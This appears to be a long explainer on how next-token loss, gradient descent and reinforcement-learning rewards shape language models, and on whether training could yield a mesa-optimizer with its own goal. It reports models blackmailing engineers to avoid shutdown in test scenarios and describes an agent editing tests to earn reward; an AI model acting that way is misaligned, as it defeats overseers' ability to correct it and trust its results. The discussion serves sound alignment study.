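# Loss functions, rewards and gradient descent, and how next-token training could produce a learned optimizer with its own goal

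## The training process and the trained network as two possible optimizers

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and a large language model has billions of weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, scores the outputs and changes the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating this many thousands of times. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an image network, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, although no programmer wrote a rule for either. After training, the weights stay fixed, and each use of the network is one run from input to output, called a forward pass.

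The training algorithm searches for weights that score well. AI safety researchers ask whether the trained network could also search, by comparing options against some criterion whenever it runs. Engineers choose the score used in training, but they would not have chosen the network's criterion, which could differ from that score.

### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model's vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words. Given some text, the network outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

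The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a huge body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and train the network to predict how each document continues, which is called next-token training. A number called the loss measures how badly the network did. If a document reads "The capital of France is Paris", the higher the probability the network gave to "Paris", the lower the loss at that word. No person has to mark the answers, because the document already contains them. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

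The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one recent model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The algorithm changed the weights after about every 100 million tokens, which works out at roughly 447,000 changes.

Pretraining yields a base model, which only continues text. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, a base model may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what usually follows in its training text. To get a model that answers, developers then use supervised fine-tuning, in which they write or collect instructions paired with good responses and train the network to imitate the responses. The loss is normally still the next-token loss, and only the text is different.

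Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces its own outputs, and each output receives a reward, a numerical score for how good it was. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from human preferences, often through a second network trained to predict them, or from a program that checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. The everyday sense of "reward" can mislead, because in the usual setup the reward goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to change the weights, and the network need never take it as an input.

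Developers mix these stages in practice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on specially generated documents that resemble pretraining text, on demonstration conversations, and in a range of reinforcement learning environments. The researchers were trying to fix a failure seen in fictional test scenarios, where models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They attributed the problem in Claude mostly to a gap in its training. Nearly all the environments meant to teach harmless behavior were plain chats, but in the tests the model operated software tools. A model's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often each occurs. Good scores within that range don't show how the model will behave outside it.

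### What counts as an optimizer

Machine learning engineers normally use "optimizer" to mean the training algorithm. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on an earlier DeepSeek model, lists two optimizers in this sense, Muon and AdamW, which both elaborate on gradient descent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the word more broadly, and most later discussion starts from its definition. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar things for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches over settings of the weights, with the loss as its objective. A planning program that works through possible sequences of moves and picks the one with the best predicted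 result also fits.

A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. The person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to separate what a system is optimized *to do* from what it optimizes *for*. Training optimizes every network to do something, but the trained network may not itself optimize for anything. For example, a network can sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs by computing some features and returning a label, without comparing plans for getting the label right.

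A language model isn't an optimizer merely because it gives a number to every token in its vocabulary. This resembles ranking options, but the numbers are only its output. To meet the definition, the network would have to generate candidates within its computation and select among them by a criterion it also represents. Networks can do this. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built in a look-ahead search, so that it predicts the results of possible actions before estimating their value. They wanted to know whether training could find such an algorithm without anyone building it in.

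The definition depends on a system's internals rather than its behavior, a choice Evan Hubinger defended in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Two networks could act identically throughout training, one by searching for outputs that serve an objective and the other by following many rules of thumb, and then might act very differently in a new situation. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent itself selects mostly on behavior and that researchers know little about the insides of networks, so behavior might be easier to reason about. Hubinger accepted the premise but replied that if training scores the two networks equally, which one emerges depends on internal properties, such as how simple each algorithm is for the network to implement.

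The reply is a good one, but the definition would be hard to apply to any given network, because networks are hard to read and, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They also leave open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent goal. A network could conceivably steer persistently toward some outcome without anything inside it that a researcher would recognize as search.

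### Base optimizer and mesa-optimizer

If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and the loss or reward by which it selects weights the base objective. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix meaning "below" that they give as the opposite of "meta". The criterion by which the network ranks its options is the mesa-objective.

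Programmers specify the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that produced good scores. After training, the base objective affects the network's behavior only through the weights it shaped, and a mesa-optimizer chooses according to the mesa-objective those weights encode. Many networks will have no mesa-objective because they are not searching for anything.

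Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as the network itself, running an optimization algorithm. They explicitly reject the idea that it is a small agent that has grown inside the network and is using it. They hoped to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", partly because it made a mesa-optimizer sound like a creature.

In much of machine learning, "learned optimizer" has another meaning: a trained replacement for gradient descent. Researchers use machine learning to improve the training algorithm, so optimization is the assigned task. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimization. A mesa-optimizer could arise from training on any task, including text prediction, if search happened to be a useful way to do that task.

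### Evolution as the standard analogy

The usual illustration is natural selection, which acts roughly as a base optimizer whose objective is inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on their genes. Most of the organisms it has produced, such as plants, rely on fixed responses, but humans also plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives the example of getting cheese from a refrigerator. Evolution produced hunger rather than a specific behavior of opening refrigerators, and a person's brain works out that opening the refrigerator is the way to satisfy that hunger.

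Human drives also differ from evolution's objective. Hardly anyone cares how common their genes will be in the next generation. People want food and sex, among much else, and for most of human history those wants led to surviving children often enough. People who use contraception still satisfy their sex drive, and do so intelligently, while doing worse on the criterion that produced it. In machine learning terms, sex was a proxy goal, a mesa-objective that matched the base objective in the training distribution but diverged from it elsewhere.

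Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy between evolution and gradient descent to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative comparison and "to some extent, an existence proof", which seems about right. Human evolution shows that a process which scores only results can produce a planner with different aims, but it doesn't show how often gradient descent would do so. The two processes also differ in ways that could matter. For example, evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets the network's weights directly.

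An unfinished forum essay, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, describes another difference between genes and network weights. Genes act repeatedly over a lifetime, so a single mutation can set up a repeating process. Search is repetitive too, because it proposes and evaluates one option after another. The networks behind most language models use each weight at only one stage of a forward pass. To evaluate several options in turn, a network like this would need near-copies of the same machinery at several depths, and the essay's author doubts that gradient descent would assemble them. The author stopped writing after finding a paper that seemed to refute the argument, but later decided that it did not. The need for near-copies is a real obstacle to long searches within one forward pass. It has less force for a model writing a long answer, because the model runs once for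 every token and takes its own earlier output as input, so it can repeat a process across the text. The essay also overstates its case by describing gradient descent as improving weights one at a time. Each step changes all the weights together, although it computes the direction for each one as if the others were fixed.

### Two questions of alignment

If a trained network can have its own objective, then checking the loss or reward is only part of making a system do what people want. There are two questions to answer: whether the base objective captures what people want, which is called outer alignment, and whether the mesa-objective matches the base objective, which is called inner alignment.

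An outer failure can happen without a mesa-optimizer. Suppose developers reward a robot for the number of strawberries it picks, and it learns to cut them into pieces so that each one counts several times. The robot earns a high reward, and the fault lies in how the reward was specified. The base model that responds to a quiz question with another quiz question is a mild case of this. It does what the next-token loss favors, which is not what the user wanted.

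Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner question with a hypothetical maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent may go to a door, or it may navigate just as skillfully to a red object. They call the second outcome pseudo-alignment, meaning that the mesa-objective matches the base objective only on the training data. The example assumes that the agent is an optimizer. A network that runs no search has no mesa-objective, though it can still behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

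Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, draws a loosely similar division. It acknowledges that training may leave a model with flawed values "whether through flawed value specifications or flawed training methods or both". A flawed specification is close to an outer failure, but flawed training methods include much more than mesa-optimizers.

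In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were confident that the machine learning systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but they left open whether later ones would. Systems have changed a great deal since then, and the question is now partly empirical, since it concerns what happens inside trained networks. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network trained only to predict the next token came to rank its possible outputs by how many humans they would cause to hug. Nobody has reported such a predictor, and it is hard to explain how training could produce a criterion so unrelated to the loss and why further training would not remove it.

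## How gradient descent turns a next-token loss into weight changes

Whether training would create or remove a criterion like the hugging one depends on what determines each weight change. In next-token training, each change depends almost entirely on how much probability the network gave to tokens already in a document.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of text split into tokens, including passages such as "The capital of France is Paris". At every position, the network outputs a score for each token in its vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, which makes every output positive and the total 1.

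The right answer at each position is whatever token the passage has next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Look up the probability that the network gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", and take the negative natural logarithm:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

The cross-entropy loss is the average, over all the tokens, of the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. For a single token, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the largest losses come from giving almost no probability to a token that then appears.

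Gradient descent lowers the loss using the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Finding the entries by trial would take an extra forward pass for every weight, which is impractical with billions of weights. Backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass, starting from the effect of each output score on the loss and working back through the layers. At each layer it uses the chain rule of calculus, which finds a number's effect on the loss by multiplying its effect on each number it feeds into by that number's effect on the loss, then adding the results.

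The algorithm then changes all the weights at once. In the notation of a survey of training algorithms, Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, the plain update rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

Here θₜ is all the weights at step t, gₜ is the gradient on that step's batch, and ηₜ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss. AdamW averages recent gradients, rescales each weight's step by how large its gradients have been, and shrinks all weights slightly toward zero. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the size of the update across the matrix's directions. These changes to the basic rule greatly affect speed and stability, but information about the text still reaches the weights only through the gradient.

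### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", and the network gives each a score of 0 after "The capital of France is". Each token then has a probability of 1/3, so the loss is −ln(1/3) = ln 3, or about 1.099.

For softmax combined with this loss, each entry of the gradient with respect to the scores is the probability the network gave to that token minus the target probability, which is 1 for the actual token and 0 for the others. With "Paris" listed first, the gradient is (1/3 − 1, 1/3, 1/3) = (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). The negative entry means that raising the score of "Paris" would lower the loss.

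Subtracting the gradient directly from the scores, with a step size of 1, changes them from (0, 0, 0) to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The probability of "Paris" rises to about 0.576 and the loss falls to about 0.551. A second step would have a smaller gradient because the error is smaller.

| | Scores (Paris, Lyon, Rome) | Probability of "Paris" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
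| After one step | 0.667, −0.333, −0.333 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| After two steps | 1.091, −0.545, −0.545 | 0.720 | 0.329 |

"Lyon" and "Rome" get exactly the same push, even though Lyon is in France, because the loss at this position depends only on the probability of "Paris" and not on how sensible the wrong answers are.

In real training, the algorithm can change scores only by changing the weights that produce them. Suppose part of the score for "Paris" is a weight multiplied by 0.5, the output of an earlier layer. At the start of the example, the gradient for that weight is −2/3 × 0.5 = −1/3, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises by about 0.033. If the earlier layer had produced 0 instead of 0.5, the weight would not have moved. A step therefore adjusts the connections that were carrying a signal on this text. Those connections also carry signals on other text, which is one reason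 to average the gradient over a large batch.

### The loss is lowest when the model matches the data

Most contexts have more than one reasonable continuation. Suppose that after "She made a cup of", documents continue with "tea" half the time and with "coffee" and "cocoa" a quarter of the time each. Each "tea" in the training data pushes the model's probability of "tea" up, and each "coffee" or "cocoa" pushes it down. On average, the gradient on the scores equals the model's probabilities minus the data's frequencies, so the pushes cancel when the model gives "tea" a probability of one half and "coffee" and "cocoa" a quarter each.

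The same result follows from the formula for the expected loss. Write P(x) for the probability of token x in the data and Q(x) for the probability the model gives it. Then

−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the true frequencies. Changing the model does not affect it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. Lowering the expected loss therefore means lowering the KL divergence, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data's.

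For the cup of tea, the entropy is about 1.040. A model that gives each drink a probability of 1/3 has an expected loss of 1.099, so its KL divergence is 0.059. A model that gives "tea" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a higher loss of 1.263 and a divergence of 0.223. It correctly ranks "tea" as the most likely drink but gives it too much probability. Next-token training therefore does not reward a model for putting all its probability on the most likely word.

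The data's probabilities are partly an idealization, because nearly every long context occurs only once in the training data and there are no frequencies to count. The network has to apply what it learned from similar contexts. A large network that sees the same text many times can also lower its training loss by memorizing the text, so developers measure the loss on held-out text, which is not used in training.

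### The model's guesses never change its training text

In pretraining, the input is a stretch of real tokens and the answers are the same stretch shifted by one position. The network predicts the next token at every position in a single forward pass. If it gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the loss at that position is high, but the context for the next prediction is still "The capital of France is Paris".

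During pretraining, a predictor can't make its task easier by steering toward predictable text, such as a document that repeats one word forever, because the document is already written. Likewise, giving extra probability to words about hugging would not make them appear more often in the training text, and the distorted predictions would raise the loss. When people use the finished model, its output does become part of its later input, but ordinary use doesn't change the weights. In reinforcement learning, however, the model trains on its own output.

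*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) points out that text written by models enters the collections used to train later ones, so models partly create what their successors have to predict. Within one training run, though, backpropagation treats the text as a constant, so the gradient doesn't reward the model for any effect its writing might have on future collections. If this slower loop between models and text favors any tendency, it does so through which text and which models people keep.

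### Later tokens train earlier computation

The final output at each position is trained only to predict the next token, but the computation behind it is also trained to help predict later tokens, even though the text is fixed.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text and revises it layer by layer. In a step called attention, each position reads from the lists at earlier positions but not later ones. In "The capital of France is Paris", the network predicts "Paris" from the position of "is", and it can use whatever earlier layers computed at "capital" and "France". If the prediction is poor, backpropagation sends part of the gradient back through attention, and the resulting weight changes alter the computation at those positions. Training therefore shapes the computation at "France" to help predict "is",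 "Paris" and anything later that depends on it.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measured how much this matters. They wanted to know why transformers come to represent things that don't help with the immediate next token. They call a feature useless in this sense if some optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. For any position and layer, they split the gradient into three parts, which add up to the whole:

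- The direct part comes from the loss on the next token, by way of the numbers at that position.
- The pre-cached part comes from the losses on later tokens, which read those numbers through attention.
- The shared part doesn't pass through those numbers at all. It exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that training builds where it is useful also runs where it isn't.

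The researchers then trained small models with parts of the gradient removed. They removed pre-caching with "myopic" training, which blocks gradients from flowing back through attention to earlier positions. They removed sharing by giving the early and late positions separate weights.

In one artificial task, a sequence opens with random tokens and then continues with whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the opening. To solve it, the network has to record at each position whether the previous token was "A", which doesn't help it predict the next random token. Myopic models could not learn the task, with or without shared weights. The task needs a two-stage mechanism in which only the second stage affects a prediction, so these models never received a gradient that would have built the first. In this task and a simpler one, the feature that didn't help predict the next token was hardest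 to read from models that lacked both pre-caching and sharing.

Rofin and colleagues ran a more natural test with the board game Othello, in which the occupied squares determine which moves are legal. They trained a transformer on random games, written as lists of moves, and then fitted linear readouts to see whether its internal numbers encoded the board. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The network encoded these squares less well than the others, but still better than chance.

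The gradient measurements explain both results. For squares that mattered to the next move, the direct part clearly helped the feature develop, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.85 to 12.38 on the researchers' scale. For squares that didn't matter yet, the direct part had no detectable effect (−4.69 to 2.74), while pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both helped. Sharing seems to have contributed more, so much of what might look like preparation for later moves was a side effect of using the same weights everywhere.

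Removing pre-caching raised the loss substantially on ordinary language. On simple children's stories, myopic models reached a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for normally trained ones. This difference of 0.76 means that the normal models gave the actual next token a little more than twice the probability, on a geometric average. How far into the story an excerpt came from was the feature that depended on pre-caching. Grammar didn't explain the gap, since parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally readable in both kinds of model. These were very small models reading 64 tokens at a time, so the size of the gap may not carry over to large ones.

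The researchers studied only the finished version of Google's Gemma 2, because retraining a large model many times would have cost too much. They switched off individual features and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that affected almost only the next prediction, or almost only later ones, were more likely than other features to be about code and other formal structure.

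They also found a negative correlation between how much a feature mattered for later predictions and how well a simple readout could use it to guess tokens up to five places ahead. They take this as strong evidence that such guesses succeed because neighboring predictions need similar information, rather than because the network plans. That is a fair reading of an average over many features, but the average can't rule out particular cases in which a model chooses a word in advance.

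Either way, pre-caching prepares for later text without any preference about what that text will be. The gradient favors notes that make existing text easier to predict, but not notes that would bring about one continuation instead of another, because no continuation in training depends on them.

### When prediction requires tracking the world

An Othello network that predicts well has to keep track of the board, more or less, because legal moves depend on it. Dalla Riva asks when predicting well requires a model to track facts in general. The analysis starts with a set of world states, which are hidden facts that text depends on, such as which language a page is in or which box a character has put a ball in. A model may distinguish two states or merge them, responding to both in the same way.

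Dalla Riva proves that the lowest loss a model can reach with a given way of merging states is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy that would remain even if the model knew the state exactly. The second is an excess that measures how much the merged states differ in their next-token probabilities. In each context, this excess is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each merged state's next-token probabilities to the average of those probabilities across the merged states.

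Suppose the ball is equally likely to be in the red box or the blue one, and the story then reads "She found it in the box that was". A model that represents the two states differently can predict the color with certainty, but one that represents them identically can do no better than give each color a probability of 0.5. Its loss on each such context is therefore higher by ln 2, or about 0.693. The average excess is about 0.007 if one training context in a hundred depends on which box holds the ball, and zero if none does.

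The excess loss vanishes only when every pair of merged states leads to the same next-token probabilities in essentially all training contexts. Next-token training thus favors tracking a difference only if it shows up in the text. From this, Dalla Riva predicts that pressure toward simpler models should first remove the distinctions that reduce the loss only a little. He also predicts that a model that is optimal on its training text can still do badly in use if people ask it about differences the text never brought out. Prompting would not help in that case, because if a model with fixed weights responds identically to two states in every context, no prompt can make it distinguish them.

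Dalla Riva tested the theory on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating languages as the world states. In exact calculations on held-out text from *Alice* and the *Manifesto*, the number of groups that had to stay separate rose from one to five as the number of contexts grew, and the excess loss equaled the predicted term. Because the equality is a theorem, the match is more a check on the calculation than evidence about large models. Dalla Riva also says that the result describes the optimum and does not prove that gradient descent reaches it.

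### Networks with different internals can have the same loss

In Dalla Riva's theory, a model represents two states as distinct if its outputs for them differ. Neither this definition nor the loss depends on how the network produces its outputs. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the training text have the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

A network that completes sums such as "17 + 25 =" by memorizing every sum in its training text could have the same training loss as one that has learned to add and carry, but only the second would get a new sum right. Similarly, the searching and rule-following networks in Hubinger's argument could have equal training losses but behave differently on new inputs.

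A network's internals still affect how training changes it. The loss is computed from outputs, but the gradient runs back through the internal connections, so two networks with equal outputs will generally receive different weight changes. Which network training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the data and the training algorithm. AdamW even acts on the internals directly, though crudely, by shrinking the weights regardless of the text's content. But nobody can determine from a low loss which algorithm the network uses to achieve it, or whether the network contains a mesa-objective.

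### What OpenAI's record of falling loss shows

Companies have usually kept their pretraining losses private. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses going back to the 2022 model GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He reports the loss as log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. He also describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor because the more probability a model gives to the text that follows, the fewer bits it takes to store that text.

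The figures come from a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probability assigned to the actual next token therefore rose from roughly 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model. That increase seems small compared with the difference in what the models can do, partly because much of any file is easy to predict, so an average over all its tokens can hide large gains on the few that require real understanding.

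METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sharp bend has more than one possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the steep part reflects catching up and may not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which would make losses per token hard to compare. It also notes that the held-out set is small. These points don't cast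 doubt on the fall in loss, but they make the exact ratio of 7.1 a weak basis for forecasts.

The record also shows how much a pretraining loss can miss. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the pretraining loss is measured.

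Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same pattern in models whose weights are public. Among reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers have since suggested that loss and capability indexes also diverge because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

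Falling loss is good evidence that base models are getting better at predicting text, and in practice better prediction has come with broader abilities. But loss does not show whether a model predicts by search, by stored rules or by some mixture. Pachocki's proposal reflects this limitation. As Anthropic's chief science officer describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a separate milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models.

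## What changes when the loss is replaced by a reward

Pretraining text supplies the correct next token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm has only the reward for what the model wrote, and it must use that one number to adjust every weight. Backpropagation alone can't do this, because the model samples its tokens randomly and a pass-or-fail test has no useful gradient.

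### The policy gradient

Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, because it determines how likely each possible action is. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces the complete output y, and R(y) for the reward that y receives. Training tries to raise the expected reward J:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

The sum covers every possible output. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, so the gradient of J is Σ R(y) ∇π(y). Nobody could compute that directly, since a language model has far too many possible outputs. But the gradient of a logarithm, ∇ln π, is ∇π divided by π. Replacing ∇π with π ∇ln π gives

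∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ln π(y) = E[R ∇ln π]

The E stands for the average over outputs that the model itself produces, which the algorithm can estimate from a small sample. It has the model write a few outputs and uses backpropagation to find the weight change that would make each one more likely. It then multiplies each change by that output's reward, averages the results, and moves the weights in that direction, which is uphill this time.

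The term ∇ln π(y) is the direction in which next-token training would move the weights if y were a document in the training data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes reinforcement learning as guess and check. The model generates guesses, a reward function checks them, and training applies the next-token loss to each guess, weighted by its reward.

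Only differences in reward matter, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The outputs' probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples a group of outputs for one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every output in the group earns the same reward, the group's rewards don't change the weights.

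### One choice under both objectives

Suppose the training text answers a certain question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The next-token loss is then lowest when the model assigns A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3.

Now suppose the same model enters reinforcement learning, where A earns a reward of 1.0 and B earns 0.9. The expected reward is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. With softmax, the gradient on each answer's score is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average:

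A: 0.7 × (1.0 − 0.97) = +0.021

B: 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.97) = −0.021

B becomes less likely even though it earns a good reward, because A earns a better one. As long as B has any probability, the average reward stays below 1.0 and the gradient favors A. The gradient shrinks as B becomes rare, to only about 0.001 when A has a probability of 0.99, so training approaches always giving A but never quite reaches it. If B earned 0.99 instead of 0.9, training would be slower but would head for the same place, so a reward of 0.9 doesn't lead the model to give B 90% as often as A.

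These are averages, and the update from a single sample can go in the wrong direction. If the model writes B and the algorithm multiplies the gradient by B's reward of 0.9, B's score rises by 0.63 for a step size of 1. If the algorithm first subtracts the average reward of 0.97 from B's reward, B's score falls by 0.049 instead.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the text fluent. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the new model to the starting one, π₀. The best policy under this objective reweights the starting probabilities:

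π\*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of A against B are (0.7/0.3) × e^(0.1/0.1), or about 6.3 to 1, so A gets about 86%. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) examines when the match is exact.

| Objective | Best probability of A |
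|---|---|
| Next-token loss on text that is 70% A | 70% |
| Reward, with a penalty of β = 0.1 | 86% |
| Reward, with a penalty of β = 0.02 | 99.7% |
| Reward alone | 100% |

Tsilivis and colleagues found the same contrast in trained transformers. The models had to multiply 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1. A quarter of the training texts showed the product being built up one factor at a time, and the rest showed only the final answer. Computing the product in a single step is very hard for a network to learn, so the models could only guess on the texts without intermediate steps.

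Tsilivis and colleagues found that next-token training made the models match the mixture of long and short answers in the training data. The models wrote long answers about a quarter of the time, and these were right. Their short answers were right half the time, so overall accuracy was about 62.5%. When the researchers always took the most likely token, the models gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after about ten million training sequences. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers then quickly raised accuracy to 100%, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50.

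The simplest of these algorithms trains only on correct outputs. At the start, the network gives one long answer for every three short ones. All the long answers pass the check but only half the short ones do, so the ratio of long to short among the correct outputs is 2 to 3. After a second round it is 4 to 3, and most answers are long. The network could already multiply step by step, and the reward made it do so more often.

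### The model's output now affects what it is scored on

In reinforcement learning, each token the model writes may change the final reward, whereas in pretraining the model cannot steer toward text that is easy to predict. If developers rewarded a model for writing predictable text, repeating one word forever would earn a high reward.

Steering can therefore pay, even when the useful step earns nothing by itself. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program. It lists the files, which leads it to the broken function, and it then edits the function and the tests pass. The reward makes the whole sequence more likely, including the command that listed the files. In the basic algorithm, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sets out, the action at time t is reinforced in proportion to its return,

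Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. A language model usually gets one reward at the end, which all its tokens share.

An agent can also get reward by changing things the developers never meant it to change. If it can edit the test file, changing the tests may earn as much reward as fixing the program. But training can reinforce a cheat only if the model tries it, however much reward the cheat would earn.

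The policy gradient raises the probability of a rewarded output whether or not a plan produced it. A fixed habit of listing files first would get the same reinforcement as a decision to list them to find the broken function.

### Whether a network trained on reward pursues reward

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a network and should not be confused with the network's goal, although textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximize its reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and he thought reinforcement learning would not usually produce one.

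Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In his main example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were at work, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but its decisions have never depended on thoughts about the button, so training has not strengthened any tendency to press it.

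One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce networks that aim for high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward. In a case like the maze with red doors, it selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. He also cites the mismatch between what evolution selects for and what animals want. He adds that a robot that already aimed to put trash away would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it might change that aim.

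The policy gradient supports the part of this argument that concerns definitions. The reward enters only as a multiplier, after the network has produced its output, and the network need not represent it. The formula doesn't settle whether trained networks will in fact care about reward, which depends on what computations are available for training to strengthen. Turner later limited the essay's claims to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without building a model of the world to plan with.

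A common reply is that even these simple methods can train a network that runs a more sophisticated algorithm of its own. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the network has no inputs, it learns to choose left. When the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its weights. A second network receives a record of its recent rewards as input and is trained through many such swaps. It can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and once trained, it does this even with its weights frozen. The outer algorithm only reinforces actions, but it has trained a network that runs its own process for tracking the reward.

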